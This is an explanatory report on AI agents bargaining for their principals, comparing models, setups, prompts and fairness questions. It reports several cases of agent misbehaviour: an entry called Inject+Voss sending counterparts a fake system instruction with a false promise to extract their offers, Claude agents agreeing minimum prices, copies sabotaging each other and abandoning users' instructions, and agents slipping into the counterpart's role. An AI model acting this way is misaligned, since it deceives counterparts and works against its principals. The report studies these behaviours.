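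Knowing the other side's limit is also of little use to an agent that can't make an offer. In the two-message game, the researchers compared sellers who alone knew the exact values with sellers in games where both sides knew only that a deal was possible. The informed sellers gained more with all ten models when they opened, but the same or less with nine of the ten when the buyer opened.

Each condition had 30 negotiations or auctions, and the researchers' error estimates don't include how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again. The fall from 97.4% to 62.1% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the small change for Claude Sonnet 5 could be noise.

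### One model under two voting rules

A voting rule can have a similar effect. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of GPT-4.1 each represent a group and told each copy to get the best payoff for its group. One copy chose the final plan and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

In 12 of the games, the three groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans would leave them all better off. Ali played each of these games under two rules and with two ways of sharing messages, which gave 24 votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 plans passed, and each left one group worse off than under the fallback. Only two plans passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

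The change in voting rule alone could make GPT-4.1 look agreeable under majority rule and stubborn under unanimity if we counted only the deals. All 15 plans that passed by majority would have failed on the same ballots if they had needed all three votes.

Ali then examined who was responsible for the failures, using 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B under unanimity. Before the proposer chose a plan, the group most at risk publicly asked for one. These were the payoffs in one game:

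| Plan | Proposer's group | Group making the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group voted against the proposal, under which it would have lost nine points, and everyone received the fallback. From the vote alone, this group looks responsible for the failure to agree, but it had asked for a plan that would have benefited all three groups. The proposer had also passed over a compromise that would have given its own group 57 points instead of 41.

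In each of the 60 games, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that the plan needed three votes, but showed only one copy how many groups would gain under each plan. This count raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games, only the copy with the count reached such an agreement, and in one game only the copy without it did.

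The improvement is less impressive as a sign of strategic skill. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered one of them in half the games, almost exactly as often as the proposer with the count did. Without the count, the proposer did far worse than chance because it kept choosing the plan that gave its own group the most, which was bound to fail.

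The voters made no mistakes in either condition. They approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose rejected the other 83. The task was easy because the prompt showed each voter its payoff from the plan beside its payoff from the fallback. A buyer's agent in a long conversation about delivery dates and warranties has to make that comparison for itself.

This experiment differs from two-party haggling because the proposer made one final offer from a short list and every payoff was public. It still shows that a low agreement rate can come from greedy proposals rather than stubborn refusals. Rules that let a deal pass over someone's objection can also produce a high agreement rate.

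### How much could this explain in Microsoft's test?

SocialReasoning-Bench's purchase task, in which all four models paid close to their users' maximum, has several of these features. The seller always proposes first and opens above the buyer's maximum. The talks last at most ten rounds, and the buyer has only one seller. Buying nothing scores 0, the same as paying the maximum.

The seller's opening price alone could turn a mild bargaining fault into a score of zero. Suppose the laptop's seller asks $700 and the buyer offers $500. If they split the difference, the buyer pays $600 and scores 0. To reach $500 by splitting the difference, the buyer would have to open at $300, which is $100 below the seller's floor. A buyer that accepts the first price within its limit would also pay $600 if the seller came down from $700 in steps of $25. If the seller opened at $500 instead, that buyer would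 score 0.5.

Even so, a counterpart who goes first and a ten-round limit can't be enough to produce such poor results. Microsoft's calendar task has both, and its counterpart is also Gemini 3 Flash and opens with a request that the user can't accept. Yet every model secured at least half of the available value, by a careful process, in more than half of the calendar tasks.

Hua and colleagues' adapted version of the purchase task is more revealing, because GPT-4.1 did better on it than on the original by about $160 of the laptop's $200 surplus. In both versions, the seller opens with a price that is bad for the buyer, and a failed purchase scores 0. These two features can't explain the difference unless the original seller opened much higher relative to the buyer's ceiling.

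The remaining possible causes are the seller's behaviour, the prompts and the software that connects the agents. Microsoft's comparison of prompts suggests that adding advice to the buyer's prompt explains little, since it barely affected GPT-4.1. The seller is a more plausible cause, because a seller that hardly moves from its opening price would leave most buyers near their ceilings, whether they were diligent or careless. Running GPT-4.1 against both sellers, with everything else the same, would show whether the seller is the cause.

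### Different models under the same rules

The setup can't be the whole explanation, because models get very different results under identical rules. These are the scores of five buyers in the adapted purchase task, with the equivalent price for the laptop:

| Buyer's model | Score | Laptop price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before special training | 0.174 | $565 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | $455 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.767 | $447 |
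| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | $439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | $403 |

Other experiments also found differences between models in the same setup. The leading models in the test by Zhang and colleagues closed nearly every possible deal but captured different shares of the surplus. Liang and Xu kept the prompts fixed in their supply-chain game and still found that stronger models negotiated for longer and wasted less. In Erdogan and colleagues' haggling game, with exact values and six messages, Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored 0.92 for evenness, compared with 0.17 for Grok 4.7's.

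The purchase task allows a rough comparison of the effects of setup and model. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.8 higher in the adapted version than in the original. Within the adapted version, the four GPT models' scores differ by at most 0.26, though the small Qwen model scored 0.63 lower than GPT-4.1. In this task, the setup therefore mattered more than the choice among strong models. Several parts of the setup changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one raised the score.

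A harsh setup can also hide differences between models. In the original task, where every buyer scored near zero, a good negotiator and a poor one would look much the same.

Models also respond differently to the same change in the rules. In the six-message haggling game, with failed negotiations counted as zero, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both scored 0.71 for evenness when they knew only that a deal was possible. When given exact values, GPT-6 Sol rose to 0.83 and Grok 4.7 fell to 0.17. Applying the same correction for the setup to both models would therefore misjudge at least one of them, so a firm that wants to know how an agent will bargain has to test it under the rules it will face.

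## Does it matter that the other side is also an AI?

How the other side bargains seems to matter more than whether it is an AI. Agents accept poor terms from both simple programs and other language models, and strong models don't consistently settle sooner with copies of themselves. In long conversations between two agents, one can start to speak for the other side, but this is probably a different problem from agreeing too soon.

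### Three claims, four opponents

An agent might be soft with everyone, softer with other AIs than with people, or softest with copies of itself. To tell which, researchers need to run the same agent, with the same instructions, against a person, a scripted program, a different model and a copy of itself. If the agent is soft with everyone, it will concede too much to all four. If it is softer with AIs, it will concede more to the two language models than to the person. If it is softest with copies of itself, it will concede most to its copy.

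The program is useful because it can behave the same way whether the researchers tell the agent that it faces a person, an AI or a copy of itself. If the agent then concedes more when told it faces a copy, its belief about the counterpart must be the reason.

Prices alone can't settle the question when the opponents are real, because some opponents bargain harder than others. In Anthropic's market, for example, an Opus buyer paid more for the broken bike when the seller was Opus than when it was Haiku. The buyer may have bargained less hard against a copy of itself, or Opus may be a better seller. If buyers running on other models also paid Opus sellers more, Opus's skill at selling would be enough to explain the difference.

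*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes part of this design, keeping an agent's persona fixed while varying whether its counterpart is a person or an AI. The aim is to learn whether a warm agent earns the same trust from both and whether a domineering one meets the same resistance.

### People may be tougher on an AI

A comparison with human opponents can mislead if people treat an AI differently. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested whether they do, with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people, and nobody knew their own label.

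In mixed groups, AI-labelled players earned about 18% less per round. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". AI-labelled players were also left out of deals more often, but worse terms in the deals they joined accounted for 71% of the earnings gap. Describing the AI as acting for a human didn't clearly reduce the gap.

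An agent may therefore get worse terms from people than from other AIs without being any softer with people. The GLEE games avoid this problem. Shapira and colleagues explain that the human players saw a name such as "Alice" and weren't told that their opponent was a language model. But a firm that has to disclose that its agent is an AI would learn more from a test in which people know this.

### Soft without an AI on the other side

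Agents can bargain badly even when the other side isn't an AI. In Liu's benchmark, the other side follows fixed rules, yet even the language model with the best overall record got far less of the surplus than a careful program did.

Comparisons with people also suggest that agents are generally soft. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) used a conquest game in which several players negotiate support and attack each other. People bargained harder than most language models, which were more willing to accept a proposal outright. People also won more often than the standard agents, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. The cautious proposals that Qian and colleagues saw in their chip-trading game also suggest that agents are soft.

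These results show that some agents are soft in a variety of settings. The same agents could still be softer with other AIs than with humans, and testing that requires comparing the two kinds of opponent directly.

### Copies against rivals

Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment allows such a comparison for three flagship models. Each model bargained with its own copy and with the other two, as buyer and as seller. Every pairing had 240 negotiations, and all of them ended in a deal. The table compares results with copies and with rivals, and the round counts against rivals are averaged over both roles.

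| Model | Seller's share, own copy | Seller's share, rivals | Rounds, own copy | Rounds, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 43% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46% | 48% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 9% | 27% | 3.8 | 3.4 |

GPT-5.2 settled sooner with a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max took longer, and Gemini-3-Pro took about the same time. These results show no general tendency for copies to settle quickly.

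Qwen3-Max looks very soft when it sells to itself, keeping only 9% of the surplus and leaving the buyer 91%. But Qwen is also good at getting a low price from any seller. Qwen sellers gave GPT-5.2 buyers 66.4% of the surplus, and against Gemini sellers, Qwen buyers got 18.2 percentage points more than GPT-5.2 buyers did. If facing a copy of itself made no difference, a Qwen buyer should get about 66.4 + 18.2 = 84.6% from a Qwen seller. The same calculation with GPT-5.2 and Gemini swapped gives 83.8%.

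The actual figure was 91.4%, so any effect specific to facing a copy accounts for at most about seven points. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, this method predicts buyer's shares of about 41% and 56%. The actual shares were 38% and 54%, so those two sellers gave their copies slightly less than expected.

If both copies are equally soft, the split can't show it. The number of rounds would be more likely to, but that number rose for one model and fell for another.

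### Telling a model that it faces itself

Telling an agent that its counterpart is a copy of itself can change how the agent behaves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) studied this in a game between two models. In each of 20 rounds, each model received ten points and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 to the player who gave it.

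GPT-4o always played against Claude Sonnet 4, but in half the games each model was told it was playing against itself. In the other half, each was told only that its opponent was another AI agent. When both models were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it was told it was playing against itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more per round if it was told this.

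Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped asking the models for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. The same two differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more. Believing that its opponent is a copy can evidently change how a model plays, but these results are weak evidence of a fixed tendency to go easy on copies. The game is also about sharing, and a model that contributes more to a shared pot may not agree to pay more when negotiating the price of a laptop.

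### Do models from one family agree more often?

The best evidence for a family effect comes from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, which paired three GPT models and two Gemini 1.5 models with one another in several simulated markets. All except GPT-4o-mini generally reached more deals with models from their own series. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets and both Gemini models in all five. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports the same pattern in nearly the same words, so it probably uses the same data and is not a replication.

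This can't be just because one company's models are more agreeable. If Gemini models were more agreeable with everyone, the GPT models should also have reached more deals with them than with each other.

The paper suggests that similar design or training gives these models compatible negotiating styles. Two models from one family may phrase offers alike, expect concessions of a similar size and recognise the same signals that a deal is close. These conventions would help both principals by saving deals that might otherwise fail through misunderstanding. But the models could also share a bias toward closing deals, in which case a better agent would have refused or improved some of the extra ones.

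Shared conventions and a shared bias towards agreement could each explain a higher deal rate between models of the same family. Negotiations with no bargaining zone, where no deal would benefit both sides, would help distinguish the two explanations. Shared conventions should make agents quicker to recognise that there is no deal to reach, while a shared bias should make them accept losing deals. Another test is to restrict both sides to numerical offers. If the higher deal rate disappears, it probably depended on wording.

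The effect may also be limited to weaker models. In the supply-chain game, the flagship models closed every deal with both copies and rivals, so the deal rate could not be higher within a family. GPT-5.2 settled in 2.5 rounds when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, compared with about four when it sold to the other companies' models. But it kept 65% of the surplus against GPT-5-mini, more than against either rival, so the quicker deal was good for GPT-5.2's principal.

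### When an agent takes the other side's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) describes agents that drop their assigned role and start to talk like their counterpart. In one hotel booking, the hotel's agent offered a late checkout for $20 more. The customer's agent began to act as the hotel's receptionist, replying that it had saved the offer and asking, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today".

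The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three versions of the seller's, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. The agents booked hotel rooms, bought cars and arranged industrial supplies, and a separate test had them act as doctor and patient. GPT-4o judged whether either agent in a conversation had taken on the other's role. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations.

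Rates of echoing ranged from 5% to about 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, at 64% to 73% across the three kinds of purchase, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and the others 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Even an explicit reminder that the agent represented only the customer didn't eliminate echoing. The exact rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. On one sample, the rate was 28% with GPT-4o as the judge and 46% with GPT-4.1.

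The customer's agent was more likely to switch roles than the seller's. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because developers mostly train models to serve customers rather than act as them. They also argue that a human counterpart would usually notice the mistake and correct it. But they didn't test agents with people, so the study can't show that echoing needs an AI on both sides.

Echoing doesn't always cost the principal money. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked $35,500 for the car and offered a backup camera for another $500. The buyer's agent, now speaking like a dealer, offered to "include" the camera at a total of $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted, saving the buyer $1,000. In another hotel booking, the customer's agent began to speak for the hotel only after the two agents had settled on $140, too late to affect the price.

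The timing also suggests that echoing and premature agreement are different failures. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as the conversation went on. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the rest, though longer conversations also give an agent more chances to echo. An agent that accepts the first offer usually finishes before echoing would begin. Forcing it to talk for longer might prevent the early acceptance but give it more time to lose track of its role.

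Requiring each agent to state its role in a separate field before writing its message reduced echoing to 9%. But the researchers tested this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models and left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rates. Part of the apparent fall from about a third therefore comes from testing different models.

### Acting alike without a plan

Copies of a model can behave alike without being soft with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents that often made the same choice independently. In one programming task, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product with the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the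 third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

But copies of a model can also fight each other. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. They sabotaged one another's work, and with two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a performance contest and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, although the eventual winner had looked for criteria that would favour its own language. Giving way may have been sensible, since only one language could win, but the users hadn't agreed to the contest.

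Two agents that both tend to agree can produce a result that looks like collusion against their principals. If each readily splits the difference on the laptop's delivery and payment dates, both principals miss out on a better trade, as if the agents had arranged not to bargain hard. They need no plan or secret message, because each would have accepted the same compromise from anyone. One check is to replace one agent with a program that makes identical offers. A merely agreeable agent should accept them as before, while a colluding agent should bargain harder once it learns that its partner has been replaced or sees that the partner has stopped cooperating. Messages proposing to hold back, or retaliation against a partner that bargains hard for its principal, would be stronger evidence of collusion than a poor contract.

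## Can agents be made firmer, and do principals gain?

A different prompt can get an agent a better price without any change to the model. In one set of tests, it more than tripled what a buyer's agent saved its principal. But a tougher agent can also lose deals, and some principals would rather be generous.

Not every prompt helps. Microsoft's advice to push for the best outcome barely affected GPT-4.1, and making agents plan their trades did not clearly improve results in the car negotiation. Giving the agent a way to score each possible deal has worked better.

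### A formula for a good deal

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* calls its score MERIT. For a buyer, it is

1.01 · *CS* + 0.88 · *NP* + 1.10 · *AR*.

*CS*, for consumer surplus, is the buyer's share of the surplus, which is the same as outcome optimality. *NP*, for negotiation power, is the drop from the seller's first price as a fraction of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. *AR*, for acquisition ratio, measures how similar the item is to the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 when only one item is for sale. A perfect deal scores 3 and a failed negotiation scores 0.

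Suppose the laptop's seller first asks $700. A deal at $520 gives the buyer 0.4 for *CS* and 0.6 for *NP*, so it scores 2.04. A deal at the full $600 still scores 1.40.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of negotiations from the buyer's point of view, and the researchers chose the weights that best predicted the workers' preferences. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the full score reached 0.80 and profit alone reached 0.68. In half of the pairs, the buyer got a different product in each negotiation, so part of the improvement probably comes from counting whether the buyer got the right one.

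During a negotiation, the agent can't calculate its true score because it doesn't know the seller's cost, and it isn't told the score between turns. Its instructions contain the formula and tell it to guess the cost, keep the guess as low as is realistic, and privately work out how possible deals would score. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* describes this as a loop in which the agent thinks about its next move, scores it and uses the result in further reasoning. One buyer first assumed a cost of $300. When the seller came down by only $50, the buyer took this as a sign of firmness and raised its guess to $350.

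The low guess gives the agent a reason to hold out. If the laptop's buyer thinks the seller's floor is $400, a price of $500 seems to give the buyer half of the surplus, but only a third if the buyer guesses $300.

### What happened to deals and profits

The researchers tested the formula with newer models buying single products from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. The table shows the buyer's average gain per negotiation, counting failed negotiations as zero, with the deal rate in brackets.

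| Buyer's model | Ordinary reasoning | With the formula | Fixed price schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 (99.6%) | $30.70 (99.1%) | $25.10 (50.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 (100%) | $24.10 (99.8%) | $6.30 (12.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 (99.8%) | $19.60 (99.8%) | $40.60 (67.1%) |

All three buyers gained more with the formula and lost almost no deals. Prices fell by only 3% to 5%, but the buyers had been paying close to their limits, so a small discount made a large difference to their gains.

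Older models also closed more deals with the formula. Against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's deal rate from 63.2% to 99.8%. GPT-4o's negotiations with the same seller took more turns with the formula than with ordinary reasoning. The researchers say ordinary reasoning leads agents to settle too quickly.

The last column shows a cruder method called OG-Narrator. A program raises the offer in equal steps from half of the buyer's limit to the full limit, and the model writes the messages. For the laptop, the offers would run from $300 to $600. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a third of its deals with this method, but it gained about $60 on each one it closed, compared with about $20 with the formula, so it earned twice as much per negotiation. The formula had improved Claude's bargaining but still conceded a lot of money to the seller.

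DeepSeek-V3.2 closed only 12.2% of its negotiations under the same schedule. The program set the offers for both models, so the difference probably came from how they worded their messages or when they accepted or left.

The scoring formula may make agents too cautious, because more than a third of the maximum score comes from buying the right item at any price. When the laptop's buyer could accept $520 or risk the sale by insisting on $480, insisting made financial sense if the seller's chance of agreeing was above 67%, but it raised the expected score only if that chance was above 86%. The prompt also tells the agent to avoid a failed deal. Like a training bonus for closing deals, the formula and this instruction can lead an agent to accept an offer when its principal would have risked the deal for a better price.

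### Does the agent need the formula?

The formula may help partly by giving the buyer a goal that its original prompt left out. In the published example, the seller is told to get the highest possible price. The buyer is given a budget and allowed to be cunning, but it isn't told that a lower price is better.

The method also leads the buyer to reason more about the seller. In ten negotiations, 21 of the 82 sentences in GPT-4o's private reasoning were about the seller's costs, profits or next move when it used the formula, compared with 1 of 48 when it used ordinary reasoning.

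The researchers then tried a prompt without the formula that asked the buyer to consider the seller's likely minimum price, how flexible the seller seemed, and how the seller might react to the next offer. These questions added no instruction to get a lower price, but they raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.12 to 1.64, slightly more than the formula did (1.61). Using both gave 1.65.

These results come from one project reported in two papers. The papers share four authors, and their scoring weights match to four decimal places. The 2025 paper calls the score HAMBA. The 2026 paper renames it MERIT, adds newer models and reports the buyers' profits.

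### A contest between prompts

The MIT-led competition, held online in February 2025, tested a much wider variety of instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues published the results as a preprint that year and in PNAS in 2026. The figures here come from the preprint.

Participants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers also told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the participant's advice. This made it easier to attribute differences in the results to the instructions, but it means the competition provides little evidence of how the model bargains by default.

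In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. Participants then saw their results and revised their instructions, and 197 agents entered the final round. These agents negotiated a chair's price, a job contract and a rental contract. In each task, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, and dominance meant assertively pursuing one's own interests, for example by making an ambitious first offer or using a good alternative as leverage. The same instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings describe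 the participants' instructions, which the agents may not have followed.

The table shows the average change in an agent's own result with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. A dash means no statistically significant effect.

| Task | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | – | – |
| Used chair | +$3 | – | +$3 | +$4 |
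| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | – | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | – | – |

For comparison, agents gained an average of $37 on the table, $28 on the chair, 1,634 points on the job contract and 1,900 on the rental contract, counting failed negotiations.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Judging by the figures, 50 more points of warmth raised the deal rate by roughly ten percentage points in the two contract tasks. An impasse in those tasks gave each side only 500 points, while a deal typically gave each side more than 2,000.

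Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any task. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, writes that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. Judging by the preprint's figures, coldness seems to have caused this more than assertiveness did. So a principal may be able to ask for a firm agent without losing deals, if the agent is also friendly. One successful entry, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. According to MIT Sloan, it was good at both reaching deals and claiming value for itself.

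Warmth raised the total value created for the two sides, but only by making deals more common. Warm agents' completed deals were worth no more to the two sides combined than cold agents' were, so warmth doesn't seem to help agents find better trades between issues.

The same goes for the counterpart's satisfaction, which the agents reported in a questionnaire developed for people. In the table negotiation, where the average rating was 5.1, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by about half a point. Among completed deals, the increase was only 0.02. Counterparts seem to have been happier mostly because they got a deal, rather than because the other side was nice to them.

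Warm agents' worse terms per deal may partly reflect which deals they closed, rather than softness. Suppose a friendly buyer keeps an unyielding seller talking and eventually pays $580 for a laptop worth $600 to the principal, while a cold buyer gets no deal. The sale lowers the friendly buyer's average gain per deal but leaves the principal $20 better off. Warm agents' conversations also weren't significantly shorter. Dominance lengthened conversations by about two messages for every 50 points.

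The results don't prove that making an agent warmer will help it negotiate, because participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have given other good advice as well. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations. Newer models may respond differently to the same advice, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024.

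The competition's overall ranking is a poor guide for a principal who only wants money, because agents also earned credit for creating joint value, leaving a good impression and using few messages. An agent that finished quickly and pleased its counterpart could have ranked above one that gained slightly more for its principal.

### When a tougher agent earns less

The tough laptop buyer's agent described earlier gains $150 per deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations, so it averages $90 per negotiation. A friendlier agent that gains $100 per deal and closes 95% averages $95. The tougher agent would come out ahead if it closed more than about 63%. A firm can't choose between the two by looking only at the prices they obtained, because failed negotiations don't have a price.

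The comparison also depends on whether the buyer can try another seller after a failed negotiation. With a second, similar seller available, the tougher agent's average gain rises to $126 and the friendlier one's to about $100. The tougher agent needs the second negotiation in 40% of cases and the friendlier one in only 5%, but the tougher agent still does better unless a second negotiation costs more than $75 in time and trouble. Someone buying a common laptop can therefore use a much more demanding agent than someone who needs a rare part from the only supplier.

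The seller's alternatives matter too. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. In a more balanced negotiation, warmth can keep the talks going.

### What if the principal doesn't want the lowest price?

These calculations all assume the principal cares only about money. In Anthropic's trial with employees' belongings, some people asked for a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. An extra $10 for a bike may not be worth a colleague's lasting resentment at having overpaid.

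Considerate agents can do nearly as well as ruthless ones. In Anthropic's later book market, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A book swap leaves little to haggle over, though, so the gap could be larger when an agent negotiates a salary or a supply contract.

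Repeat business can make a generous price profitable. Suppose a firm buys a laptop from the same supplier every year. It gains $100 each time it pays a moderate price, and there is a 90% chance that the supplier will deal with it again the following year. If *g* is the gain per purchase and *r* the chance of another one, the expected total is

*g*/(1 − *r*),

or $1,000 in this case. A harder bargain might gain $150 each time but reduce the chance of another purchase to 70%. The total would then be only $500. The harder bargain pays off only if the chance stays above 85%. The competition can't show how large this effect is for agents, because every negotiation was a single encounter with no memory of earlier ones.

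Many people would also rather have the laptop today than save $5 by answering another question from their agent.

One person who asks an agent to be kind may want polite messages and the best possible price, while another may want to give a colleague a discount. An agent can be warm and dominant at the same time, so it shouldn't assume that the first person also wants to give a discount.

### Loyalty and fairness

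The first argument for firm advocacy is that an agent's concessions come out of its principal's money. If a buyer's agent pays an extra $40 to be fair, the buyer loses $40, probably without noticing. The agent usually doesn't know whether the buyer or the seller is richer. Meeting halfway isn't reliably fair either, because it rewards a greedy opening offer. The seller can have an agent too, and neither side can rely on its own agent if that agent also works for the other side without saying so.

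The case for fairness starts with the cost to the other side. If the friendlier laptop-buying agent closes 95% of its negotiations at $500, the buyer and seller each gain $95 on average. If the tougher agent closes 70% at $450, the buyer's average gain rises to $105, but the seller's falls to $35. A buyer who cares only about its own result would still prefer the tougher agent.

If a company's models represent both buyers and sellers, making all of its agents tougher wouldn't make its customers richer as a group, because a higher price only moves money from one customer to another and every lost sale destroys value. Unequal access to good agents is another concern. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, told the Financial Times that powerful models could provide negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest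 agents mainly go to people with the most resources.

Firmness can also turn into dishonesty, which a principal may not want even if they want a hard bargain. Eight of the nine market settings used to test MERIT allowed agents to be deceptive, and one buyer using the formula planned to make the seller think it might walk away. In the MIT competition, an agent called Inject+Voss sent counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, with a false promise that it wouldn't see the answers. The agent was one of the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterparts' satisfaction.

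Much of the conflict disappears if fairness limits the methods an agent may use, while the principal decides how much money to give away. An agent can refuse to lie and still turn down a bad price. But a rule about honesty doesn't settle cases where an honest hard bargain would badly hurt the other person, such as a tenant with nowhere else to live.

### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

Lawyers have long had to serve a client while dealing properly with the other side. In October 2026, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should do this. Colliander and Loupia (2026) relayed the story in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details are not official company policy.

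According to Colliander, two of these people said that Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The questions covered haggling over goods, customer service disputes and pay negotiations. The company had explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

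In its report on the book market, Anthropic also compared agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic suggested that AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A general exam couldn't replace that test, because an excellent negotiator can still pursue the wrong goal.

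### Who chose to be generous?

A signed assignment could help distinguish a discount the principal chose from one the model introduced. Suppose a principal is selling the laptop to a colleague and is happy to take $20 less than the best price. The instructions should state that amount, because an agent told only to "be nice" can't know how far to lower the price.

A firm could then test the agent against a scripted buyer whose behaviour stays the same. Suppose the best possible strategy would get $540, and the agent gets $500 when told that only money matters and $480 when allowed to give a $20 discount. The principal chose to give up the last $20. The agent lost the other $40 through softness or lack of skill, and would have lost it even if the buyer had been a stranger. If the agent instead got $450 when allowed to give the $20 discount, it would also have exceeded its instructions by $30.

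If the principal says nothing about the other side, the agent has no basis for giving a discount to be kind. It can still concede when refusing would probably leave the principal worse off, or it can ask what the principal wants. But asking before every concession would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. A limit agreed beforehand, such as "up to $20 for a colleague, nothing for a stranger", would let it bargain without interruptions.
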